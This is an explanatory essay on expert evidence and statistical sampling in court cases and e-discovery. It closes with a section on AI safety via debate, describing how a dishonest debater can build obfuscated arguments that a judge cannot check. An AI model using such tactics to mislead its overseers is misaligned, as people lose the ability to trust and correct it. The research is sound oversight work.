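| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

The parties seldom help with the appointment. The judge had suggested it in 54 of the 61 cases for which the researchers had an answer. One judge called it "a bitter pill" for a party to pay for testimony that harmed its case. Early appointment matters most in jury trials, because a judge sitting alone can pause a trial for weeks while an expert prepares, but can hardly keep jurors waiting that long. Of 21 experts appointed just before or during a trial, 20 served in trials without a jury.

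Judges still appoint experts in large technical cases. The economist Nancy Rose is advising Judge James Donato in the dispute between Google and Epic Games, a video-game company, over Google's control of its app store. According to MLex's *Epic, Google settlement changes not backed 'by evidence,' US judge's expert says* (2026), she told him in July 2026 that three sets of settlement changes, which Google and Epic had proposed together, did not seem to be supported by the evidence he had requested. When opponents want the same order, neither has a reason to point out the order's weaknesses, and a court-appointed expert can supply some of the missing criticism.

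### Does the expert decide the case?

The most serious objection to court-appointed experts is that a judge who cannot weigh the evidence cannot weigh the expert's opinion either, and will adopt it. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue was decided in line with the expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it was, and two said it was not and that they had relied on a separate legal analysis. Two others said the expert had explained the issues without giving advice, and three had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

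The result matched the court-appointed expert's view in 51 of 58 cases, which could mean either that judges deferred blindly or that the experts were usually right and the judges could follow their reasons. Cecil and Willging add that judges tend to appoint an expert when the parties' evidence is evenly balanced or one side has offered none, so the expert's view will naturally tip the result.

The judges' own explanations are mixed evidence of how much they deferred to the experts. Twenty-one of the 51 volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Some said it had helped them understand the parties' evidence. But the judges were describing their own independence from memory, and several plainly admired their experts, including one who called his "probably the most wonderful man I ever met".

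Juries seem to follow these experts too. Cecil and Willging learned of a dozen jury trials with a court-appointed expert. The judge thought the expert had dominated in all but three, and in those three the judge either doubted it or couldn't say. In one case with many injured workers, a court-appointed doctor examined each one, and the jury agreed with the doctor every time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. In a series of asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16.

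Judges and juries do not always follow a court-appointed expert. Brekke and colleagues found in a 1991 experiment that mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert hired by a party. The law firm Finnegan describes a patent case in which the jury disagreed with the appointed expert about which parts of the patent were obvious and which the defendant had infringed. In Oregon, Judge Jones excluded the plaintiffs' epidemiologists even though his own epidemiology adviser generally thought their reasoning and methods were sound.

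Defenders of Rule 706 can reply that the parties can at least challenge a court-appointed expert in the open, which they may be unable to do with a technical adviser. The value of that depends on how rigorously they cross-examine. Pointer's panel faced eight days of testimony on videotape, but Cecil and Willging heard nothing in their interviews to suggest that cross-examination of other experts had been rigorous. A better reply is that a judge without a court-appointed expert seldom weighs the science well, and more often has to choose between two hired experts on their manner and credentials or rule against whoever has the burden of proof.

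On the technical issue, the objection is probably mostly right. It has persuaded some lawmakers, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally bars judges from choosing their own experts on issues that a jury will decide. A less drastic response is for judges to word their questions to experts carefully. Pointer told his panel to apply the standard of proof used in their own fields, and one plaintiffs' lawyer objected that scientists demand more certainty than the law does in a civil case. The complaint was fair, because a panel can correctly say that science has not established a link while the court still has to decide whether a link is more likely than not.

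### Joint experts and experts who testify together

English civil courts usually try to make better use of experts the parties choose. Under rules in force since 1999, a judge can order both sides to share a single joint expert. The parties normally agree on the expert, and the judge can step in if they cannot. Each side can send the expert instructions, with a copy to its opponent, and ask written questions about the report. The parties usually split the fee, so a joint expert costs less than two rival experts and suits routine matters, such as valuing a house.

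A joint expert raises the same worry as one chosen by the court, because there may be no rival in the same field to notice a mistake. The Court of Appeal said in *Daniels v Walker* (2000) that a party with good reason to be dissatisfied with the joint expert may be allowed to consult its own. That protects the parties but loses some of the saving from sharing one expert.

In larger disputes, English judges commonly let each side keep its own expert and order the two to meet. The experts then write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. If the two pump engineers agreed that the tests had used a different valve, but disagreed about whether both valves would fail at the same pressure, the judge could skip most of both reports and concentrate on that question.

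The experts can then give evidence side by side. Australian courts and tribunals developed this practice, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The judge takes the experts through their remaining disagreements one at a time, and they can respond to each other directly. Lawyers can still cross-examine them. In ordinary trials the experts may testify days or weeks apart, so the judge has to remember the first one's reasoning while listening to the second.

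English judges have had express authority to hear the parties' experts together since 2013, after a pilot scheme in Manchester. Hazel Genn's 2012 evaluation of the pilot found that the judges, lawyers and experts were largely positive, but few cases had used the procedure. Their approval does not show that the decisions were more accurate. In the Alabama implant litigation, a lawyer for the manufacturers noticed that the parties' experts made admissions in front of the panel that they would not normally have made during discovery. It is harder to exaggerate in front of someone who knows the field, though a confident expert may still be more persuasive than a better one.

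Joint statements and side-by-side evidence also require both parties to have an expert. Of the 45 American judges who had appointed an expert only once, 13 had done so because at least one side offered no expert testimony, usually for lack of money.

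## When can a sample stand for the whole record?

An accountant can estimate how much a customer underpaid across 40,000 invoices by checking a few hundred drawn at random. Courts and lawyers use sampling to estimate totals, to show that something is true of everyone in a large group, and to look for rare items, such as the engineer's email among the pump maker's two million pages. A few hundred random draws will usually give a decent estimate of a total but will almost certainly miss the email. The hardest legal disputes have been about whether a sample can prove something about each member of a group.

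### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose the accountant checks n invoices and finds that a share p of them are wrong. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 80 of 400 sampled invoices are wrong, the estimated share of wrong invoices is 20%, with a margin of about four percentage points on either side. An accountant who drew many samples and put a margin calculated the same way around each result would capture the true share about 95% of the time.

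The total number of invoices does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 400 gives about the same margin of error for four million invoices as for 40,000. This makes sampling attractive when a record is too long to read, but halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

For sums of money, the margin depends on how much the amounts vary. If the average underpayment in the sample is $75, the estimated total for 40,000 invoices is $3 million. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $150, a sample of 400 gives that total a margin of about $590,000 either way.

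Finding a rare item is a different problem. If a share p of all documents are of the kind a lawyer wants, the chance that n random draws include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the documents is relevant, the chance that n random draws all miss them is (1 − p)^n. If one document in 100 is relevant, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. If one in 10,000 is relevant, the chance falls to 3%. For a single page among two million, it is about one in 6,700. The same formula applies when a judge in AI debate checks subclaims at random.

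The formula also shows how little a clean sample can prove. Suppose a lawyer reads 300 random documents from a million and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the million were relevant, a sample like this would turn up nothing only about 5% of the time, so statisticians put the 95% upper limit at about 1%. The lawyer can fairly say that relevant documents are uncommon, but there could still be 10,000 of them. To bring the limit down to ten documents, the lawyer would have to read about 260,000 and still find nothing relevant.

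All of this assumes that every item has an equal chance of selection and that whoever checks the sample judges each item correctly. If either assumption is false, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

### Ten thousand claims against the Marcos estate

Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines until 1986, and his soldiers tortured and killed thousands of people. Victims and their families sued him in the United States, and after he died they continued the suit against his estate. A jury found the estate liable for abuses that Marcos had ordered, or had known about and failed to prevent. The court still had to determine how much the estate owed the 10,059 people who had filed claims.

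The trial judge threw out 518 claims that were invalid on their face. A computer then picked 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random. A special master, Sol Schreiber, supervised depositions of the claimants in the Philippines, recommended rejecting six claims, and valued the other 131. His valuations averaged $51,719 for torture, $128,515 for a summary execution and $107,853 for a disappearance. Schreiber assumed that 5% of the untested claims were invalid and multiplied the rest by these averages. The jury was free to change his figures and did so for 46 of the sampled claims, but it adopted his awards for everyone outside the sample. The total came to over $766 million.

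The Ninth Circuit upheld this by two votes to one in *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996). The estate had challenged only the use of a sample to decide what share of the claims were valid. The majority thought the estate's legitimate interest was in the total it had to pay, so an error about a particular claimant would not matter to it if the total was right. Separate hearings would have taken 38 years at one claim a day and 250 days a year, and the damages probably exceeded everything the estate owned anyway.

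Judge Pamela Rymer dissented. She agreed that Marcos had harmed a great many people, but thought his estate had a right to a real trial on "which people, and how much". She also noted that the plaintiffs' statistician, James Dannemiller, would normally have wanted a sample of 384 claims for a margin of error of five percentage points. That number rests on the cautious assumption that half the claims are valid. Dannemiller expected far more to be valid, and assuming 90% reduces the required sample to about 138.

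That assumption turned out to be safe, since Schreiber accepted 96% of the sample. But six rejections in 137 are consistent with a true rate of invalid claims from about 2% to 9%. A bigger worry is that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not reach everyone on the computer's first list and took 13 replacements from two reserve lists. If people with false claims were harder to find or less willing to testify, the sample would understate the rate of invalid claims. The estate could have explored this at the depositions, but it did not attend any.

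### The Texas asbestos cases

Judge Robert Parker, in eastern Texas, had tried something similar with 2,298 cases brought by workers who blamed their illnesses on asbestos insulation. He estimated that even at 30 a month, closing them would take about six and a half years. According to Quimbee's *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc*, 448 of the plaintiffs died while waiting for trial.

One jury found that the manufacturers had sold dangerous products without adequate warnings, and it decided ten plaintiffs' individual cases in full. Parker then sorted all the cases by disease into five groups and drew 160 at random for two more juries, which decided only how much each person had lost. Everyone else was to receive the average award for their disease.

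| Disease | Cases | Cases in sample | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

These averages include 12 awards of zero and reflect the court's reductions to 35 awards. They still look odd, because the average award was slightly higher for pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, than for lung cancer, which is usually much more serious.

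To show that the sample was representative, a statistician compared it with the other cases on 12 characteristics, including age, smoking and years of exposure to asbestos. The plaintiffs' lawyers had supplied all the data, and he was not sure exactly what "total years of exposure" meant. No expert testified that the sampled plaintiffs' losses were representative, even though an average award depends on that.

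The plan failed mainly for legal reasons, rather than because this test was weak. In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1998), the Fifth Circuit objected that nobody had decided whether Pittsburgh Corning, the main remaining defendant, had caused any particular plaintiff's illness. Parker had planned a stage to determine which trades at which sites had been exposed to whose products. The parties replaced it with an agreement that "some" workers in each trade had been exposed enough to fall ill, and the juries in the 160 cases were told to assume sufficient exposure. Texas law required proof about "individuals, not groups", and the Constitution entitled the company to have a jury decide each plaintiff's losses.

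The Fifth Circuit therefore reversed 143 judgments in the sampled cases as well as the five extrapolated judgments before it. No sample, not even a perfectly drawn one of 1,000 cases, would have been enough, because Parker had not put a necessary question to the juries.

By then Parker had joined the Fifth Circuit, where he wrote the opinion in *In re Chevron U.S.A., Inc* (1997), a pollution case with 3,000 claimants. The trial judge had let each side choose 15 cases for a first trial. Parker allowed that trial to go ahead but barred the judge from using the results to bind anyone else. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *In re Chevron U.S.A., Inc*, thirty cases chosen this way were only a sample of the best and worst. Even with equal numbers from each side, their average is a poor guide to the other 2,970 cases.

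### Wal-Mart and Tyson Foods

In a much larger case, the Supreme Court considered the sampling plan that had worked against the Marcos estate. Three women sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees, claiming that local managers favoured men in pay and promotion. The Ninth Circuit thought the trial court could manage the claims for back pay by valuing a random sample of them and extrapolating to the rest, as in *Hilao*.

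In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected extrapolating the results from a sample of women's claims to the rest. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "Trial by Formula". Wal-Mart was entitled to show that it had a lawful reason for how it treated a particular woman, and extrapolation would have denied it that defence against everyone outside the sample.

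The justices split five to four on another question, whether the women's claims had enough in common. The plaintiffs had offered about 120 accounts of discrimination, one for every 12,500 women, and the majority thought this far too few to show a company-wide policy. The way the accounts were selected was arguably a bigger problem than their number. Lawyers had gathered them because they described discrimination, so even 12,000 could not have shown how common it was.

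The U.S. Supreme Court approved a sample in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), five years after *Dukes*, which many lawyers read as the end of sampling in such cases. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa said Tyson owed them overtime for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had never recorded that time. An expert for the workers, Kenneth Mericle, analysed 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. A second expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours to see who had passed 40 hours in a week. The class had 3,344 members, and the jury awarded $2.9 million.

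The vote in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* was six to two (SCOTUSblog). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2016), the majority asked whether each worker could have used the same sample in an individual suit. A Tyson worker could have, because under a 1946 decision, *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*, an employee whose employer kept no proper records may prove the hours worked by reasonable inference, and a study of colleagues doing the same job supports such an inference. By contrast, a woman suing Wal-Mart alone could not have used the conduct of a manager in another state to prove that her own manager discriminated.

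This is a good test because it stops a group from winning with evidence that would have been too weak for any member suing alone. It is also fairly narrow, because few defendants are legally responsible for the gap in the evidence the way Tyson was.

The two dissenters objected that the workers wore different gear and took different amounts of time, so the average could make a worker who was owed nothing seem to be owed overtime. The Federalist Society's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* warns that future plaintiffs will win this way even when many class members have no claim. Carlton Fields' *Sample This Tyson Employee Class Wins Significant but Narrow Supreme Court Victory* explains that Chief Justice John Roberts voted with the majority but doubted that the trial court could find a way to pay only the workers whom Tyson had harmed. The jury had awarded less than half of what the workers' experts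 calculated, so it had evidently not accepted Mericle's averages in full, and nobody could tell which averages it had used instead.

### A badly drawn sample

The California Supreme Court's *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2014) clearly explains how a court can get the statistics wrong. The bank had classified its small-business loan officers as outside salespeople, who do not qualify for overtime if they spend more than half their working time selling away from the office. The trial judge had his clerk draw 20 names at random from the class of 260 officers, added the two officers who had brought the suit, and heard from 21 of these 22. He found that the bank owed overtime to all 260, about $15 million in total with interest.

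Neither side's statistician had helped choose the sample size of 20. The sample put average overtime at 11.86 hours a week, with a margin of error of 5.14 hours, or 43%. The true average could have been anywhere from just under seven hours to 17. In an earlier California case, *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, experts for both sides first used a pilot sample of 50 people to measure how much the hours varied, then calculated how many people they needed. The parties questioned 295, and the margin of error was less than an hour a week.

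All the officers who testified in *Duran* said they worked mostly inside the bank, but the sample was too small to show that all 260 did. The bank's expert, Andrew Hildreth, calculated that with 19 randomly chosen witnesses, up to 36 officers might still have been outside salespeople. The reasoning is the same as for the clean sample of 300 documents, adjusted for the small class. Paying those 36 the average award of $57,000 would have cost the bank more than $2 million it did not owe.

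The sample was not properly random either. After the draw, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the case. Four of the 20 people in the sample left, compared with five of the other 250, and two of the four said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had urged them to leave. The judge removed another officer because his work seemed unusual. Another ignored a summons to testify but remained eligible for payment. The two named plaintiffs had not been chosen at random. They had replaced four earlier named plaintiffs, all of whom had testified that they worked mostly outside the office.

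The judge refused to hear about the work habits of anyone outside the sample, so the bank could not present any of this contrary evidence at trial. The California Supreme Court treated that refusal as a serious error in its own right. A defendant facing a statistical case must be able to attack the sample or show that some people are owed nothing. The court ordered a new trial and left open whether sampling could ever prove liability in such a case.

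The plaintiffs proposed a new plan based on a survey, but the trial court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The California Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Duran v. U.S. Bank Nat. Assn* (2018) and noted that it had "scoured the appellate record in vain" for the plaintiffs' margin-of-error calculations.

### Why two samples survived

| Case | Whole group | Sample | Question for the sample | Result |
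|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hilao* | 9,541 claims | 137 random claims | Share of valid claims and total damages | Upheld |
| *Cimino* | 2,298 claims | 160 random claims | Each person's damages | Reversed |
| *Dukes* | About 1.5 million women | None drawn | Who was owed back pay, and how much | Rejected |
| *Duran* | 260 loan officers | 21 people, 19 of them drawn by lot | Whether all were owed overtime, and how much | Reversed |
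| *Tyson* | 3,344 workers | 744 filmed observations | Minutes of unpaid work | Upheld |

The two samples that survived supplied a number after the law had made most individual differences unimportant. The Marcos jury had already settled liability, and the Tyson workers could rely on reasonable inference because their employer had kept no records. In the other three cases, the sample would have prevented the defendant from using an individual defence that might have defeated some claims completely. Sample size does not explain these results, since Parker's sample in *Cimino*, which failed, was larger than the one in *Hilao* and covered a bigger share of the claims.

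The defendants' choices also mattered. The Marcos estate skipped the depositions and waived most of its objections, and Tyson did not ask the trial judge to exclude Mericle's study. Pittsburgh Corning and U.S. Bank fought sampling from the start. *Hilao* may be a weak precedent for a defendant that takes part, and the Fifth Circuit said it agreed with the thrust of Rymer's dissent in that case.

### Is it fair to pay people the average?

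An average award pays too little to the people with the worst injuries and too much to those with the mildest. In the Marcos case, two people who had suffered the same torture could receive different sums because the computer had picked one of them for individual treatment. The Ninth Circuit recognised that this might violate the rights of some victims, but none of them had raised the point. As the plaintiffs described the plan, people outside the sample with false claims would also share in the money, since nobody would identify them.

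Michael Saks and Peter Blanck answered this objection in a 1992 article, *Justice Improved*, by pointing out that an individual trial does not reveal a claim's true worth either. Ten juries hearing the same case would probably award ten different sums, so a single verdict is in effect a sample of one. Averaging many verdicts in similar cases cancels out much of the luck and may bring each claimant closer to the right amount than a separate trial would.

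Paying every claimant the average award from a sample of trials can be more accurate than trying each claim separately if juries vary more than the claims do. Suppose the claims in a group are worth $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and different juries' awards for the same claim have a standard deviation of $50,000. An individual trial then has a typical error of $50,000. Paying everyone the average from 100 sampled trials has a typical error of about $21,000, nearly all of it from real differences between the claims. If the two standard deviations were swapped, individual trials would be more accurate.

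Saks and Blanck are probably right about large groups of very similar injuries, and the odd averages in *Cimino* suggest that juries can be inconsistent enough for their argument to matter. But courts rarely know how much juries vary, because they normally try a case only once. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that most juries share. The argument is much weaker when some claimants deserve nothing, as in *Duran*, because it is hard to defend paying someone with no claim just because the average is accurate. The argument also assumes that the group stays the same. If people with strong claims leave to sue alone and people with weak ones stay for the average, the average is no longer right for anyone.

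A court can avoid some of the unfairness by using the sample only to set the total and then dividing the money through a simple claims process. It can also try a random set of cases without binding anyone else, so that both sides can estimate what the remaining claims are worth and settle them.

### Measuring what a search missed

Sampling is much less controversial in discovery, where lawyers use it to check their own searches. An experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985 showed why they need to. Facciola very likely had this study in mind when he said that lawyers had found far less than they believed.

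Blair and Maron worked with lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit, who had about 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, in a searchable database. Trained staff searched for documents on the lawyers' questions and revised each search until the lawyers were satisfied. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and thought they were getting them. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved and estimated that, on average, the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents. Even that may be too high, because they sampled only the parts of the remainder where they expected to find relevant material.

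The lawyers had no easy way to notice what they had missed, because nearly four-fifths of the documents they retrieved were relevant and each search looked successful. The searches missed documents because people used different vocabulary. The case concerned an accident, but people on one side tended to write about an "event" or an "incident", and others described a technical problem without mentioning what it had led to.

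Lawyers now check for this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents that a search discarded. Suppose a search discards 900,000 documents, and a random sample of 1,500 of them contains 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, which suggests that the search missed about 9,000 relevant documents.

An opponent can learn very little from a 1% elusion rate without also knowing how many relevant documents the search found. If it found 21,000, it caught 70% of the total. If it found 1,000, it caught 10%, a smaller share than Blair and Maron's lawyers found. These estimates are also uncertain because the sample had only 15 hits. The true figure in the first case could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

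American courts accepted this kind of checking along with the software that made it necessary. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding, in which lawyers label some documents and software learns to sort the rest, for a collection of about three million documents. The defendant's plan included a final check of 2,399 random discards, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. Even if all 2,399 had been irrelevant, the discards could still have included more than 3,000 relevant documents. Peck did not require perfection, which reading everything by hand would not have achieved either. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported in 2011 that, in a set of test searches, software-assisted teams found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for teams reading by hand.

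Newer AI review tools skip much of the training. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what is relevant, and a language model reads each document, decides whether it is relevant, and gives its reasons. A model should be better than a keyword search at finding documents that say "incident" instead of "accident". But it can misread an instruction in the same way across a million documents, and an opponent cannot tell from a few well-reasoned examples whether that has happened. The elusion test works on any search method, as long as someone other than the model reads the sample, preferably without knowing what the model decided.

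Mistakes by the person reading the sample can distort the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose only one discarded document in 1,000 is relevant, but the reader wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 100 as relevant. The reported elusion rate will then be about eleven times too high. Having a second lawyer check every document marked relevant costs little and removes most of this error. That check won't find relevant documents the first reader missed, so a few of the documents marked irrelevant need a second reading too.

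An elusion test measures how well the search did overall, so it cannot rule out that the engineer's email is in the pile. If one document would decide the case, the hospital is better off searching the engineer's mailbox for the weeks around the test, or asking the engineer under oath.

### Twenty million conversations with ChatGPT

Copyright suits against AI companies have produced some of the largest samples any court has ordered. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in New York, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To see how often this happened, they asked for users' conversations. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of them.

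In 2025 OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million conversations, which its expert thought was plenty. The news organisations asked for 120 million so that they could follow changes over time. OpenAI said it would need about 12 weeks to retrieve 20 million conversations and remove identifying details, and about 36 weeks for 120 million. The news organisations eventually accepted the smaller sample.

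OpenAI's expert was surely right about estimating an overall rate. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced an article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 examples, and the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 4% of its value. The larger sample would have improved that to about 2%. The news organisations' argument was stronger for narrower questions. If one conversation in a million copied a particular newspaper, a sample of 20 million would contain only about 20 examples, too few to say much about how the rate changed from month to month.

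OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. It said 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, and that giving those conversations to the plaintiffs would invade its users' privacy. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She thought conversations without copied articles could still bear on fair use, OpenAI's main defence, and that removing those details, along with a confidentiality order, protected users well enough. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

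The ruling makes sense statistically. Nobody can calculate how often something happens from only the cases in which it did, and after Blair and Maron, a plaintiff has good reason to distrust a search that its opponent designed and ran. But the burden falls on people outside the case. By OpenAI's figure, about 2,000 of the conversations were relevant, and the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts received almost 20 million that were not. Wang might have reduced that burden by having a neutral expert run the searches and test the discarded conversations, though it would have taken longer.

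Music publishers suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics had a similar argument about how large a sample is needed to measure something rare. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen settled on five million pairs of prompts and answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. If lyrics appeared in one answer in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain about 500 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9% of its value.

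Anthropic had supported its position with a statement from one of its data scientists, Olivia Chen, that cited a real academic article with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation and had not caught the errors. The publishers' lawyers looked up the article, and van Keulen struck out the passage that relied on it.

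## Why can a very long argument defeat an AI debate?

A random sample of steps will usually miss a single false step in a long argument. AI debate relies instead on an opponent who can point to the false step, so the judge has to check only that one. This fails if a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither debater knows where the false step is.

### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

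In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks a subclaim it thinks is false. The first debater then splits that one, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. Whoever is right about that claim wins the whole debate.

*AI safety via debate* illustrates this with counting primes. Suppose a debater says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million. The debater must say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some subtraction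 and tests whether that number is prime.

Counting primes is in PSPACE, the class of problems that perfect debaters could settle according to the paper's theorem. A problem is in this class if a computer with unlimited time can solve it using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Counting primes qualifies because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves also qualifies.

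The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An opponent who says the lower half is wrong has to know the right count for it. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes only about 200 rounds, but the best counting method the paper cites needs something like 2^100 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) identifies this assumption as a limit on the original proposal.

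Irving, Christiano and Amodei did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Supporters of debate hoped that a capable AI could use shortcuts to find the false branch without doing the whole calculation.

### The physics debates

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The debaters argued about short, tricky physics questions. One asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

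Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team introduced recursion to prevent this, but the dishonest debater then exploited ambiguous words.

In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, for example, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over. The debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", using whichever one suited the part of the argument under attack. If the term means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it includes the air, the displacement does not change.

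The team's answer was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge both. The team could not copy people, so its human debaters instead went back and replayed part of the debate when an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. This result also assumes unlimited computing power.

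Elizabeth Barnes, one of the researchers, found another problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She came up with an argument for the wrong answer that used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not say which step was wrong.

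### How to hide a flaw from yourself

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often create an obfuscated argument deliberately. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, and a few false steps are enough to make it wrong. But the argument has so many steps that the opponent is unlikely to find a false one, and the debater who wrote it doesn't know where the false steps are either.

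The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts it, argues that the wrong answer follows from it, and then uses the same method to defend both assertions.

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Suppose F is false and, as far as either debater knows, A has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each of them again with another even-chance statement, which gives four subclaims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, 1,023 of the 1,024 subclaims are true. An opponent who can follow only one branch has less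 than a 0.1% chance of ending at the false one.

Cross-examination catches a debater that changes its story, but this debater can give the same answers every time, and a saved copy of it can't locate the flaw any better. The team's other rules don't help much either. One lets the opponent argue that the subclaims are true but misleading as a whole. In the logic example, the subclaims would prove F if they were all true, so they aren't misleading in that way.

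Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length that a judge with limited time and a source of random numbers can check. This removes most of what the 2018 theorem seemed to offer, because if the debaters can write out the whole proof, a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step without an elaborate debate.

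### Why not reject every argument of this kind?

A judge who rejects every long argument that collapses if one step is false may also reject honest arguments, which can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments and had about 30 subclaims in each before they were halfway through. To side with the honest debater on the final subclaims, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and the possible errors are independent, the judge can be only about 74% sure that all 30 are right. With 100 steps, this falls to about 37%.

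A dishonest opponent can therefore claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in a true argument, just as an honest opponent does with a false one. If the judge requires the opponent to name the mistake, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge accepts a general suspicion, long honest arguments lose.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a fragile argument. A debater says that most of the papers on a question support a claim, because 50 of the 99 do. One bad paper among the 50 would remove the majority, so the opponent has to check all 50. If two-thirds of the papers supported the claim, a few bad ones would make no difference.

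A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to justify to a judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to someone without that experience.

The physics debates are suggestive, but they are a small body of evidence. Barnes and Christiano do not give a success rate for the tactic. The reader who suggested the second debate asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically". Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and suggest that debaters may tend to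 drift towards it. That may be right, but the OpenAI team was looking for ways to break its own rules, so it was likely to find some. An AI system in training would also look for whatever wins, though it might find a different tactic.

### A number with factors that nobody can find

The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a computer can quickly show, without finding the factors, that a number this size is composite (divisible by something other than 1 and itself).

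For example, a calculation can show that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p − 1) always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which computers use for large numbers, is a more reliable version of this check.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It only has to rule out factors up to the square root, so it divides that range into q intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these q claims is false, because the smaller of the two primes must be in one of the intervals. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that one claim is false. But to identify the false claim in round after round, the opponent would have to factor the number.

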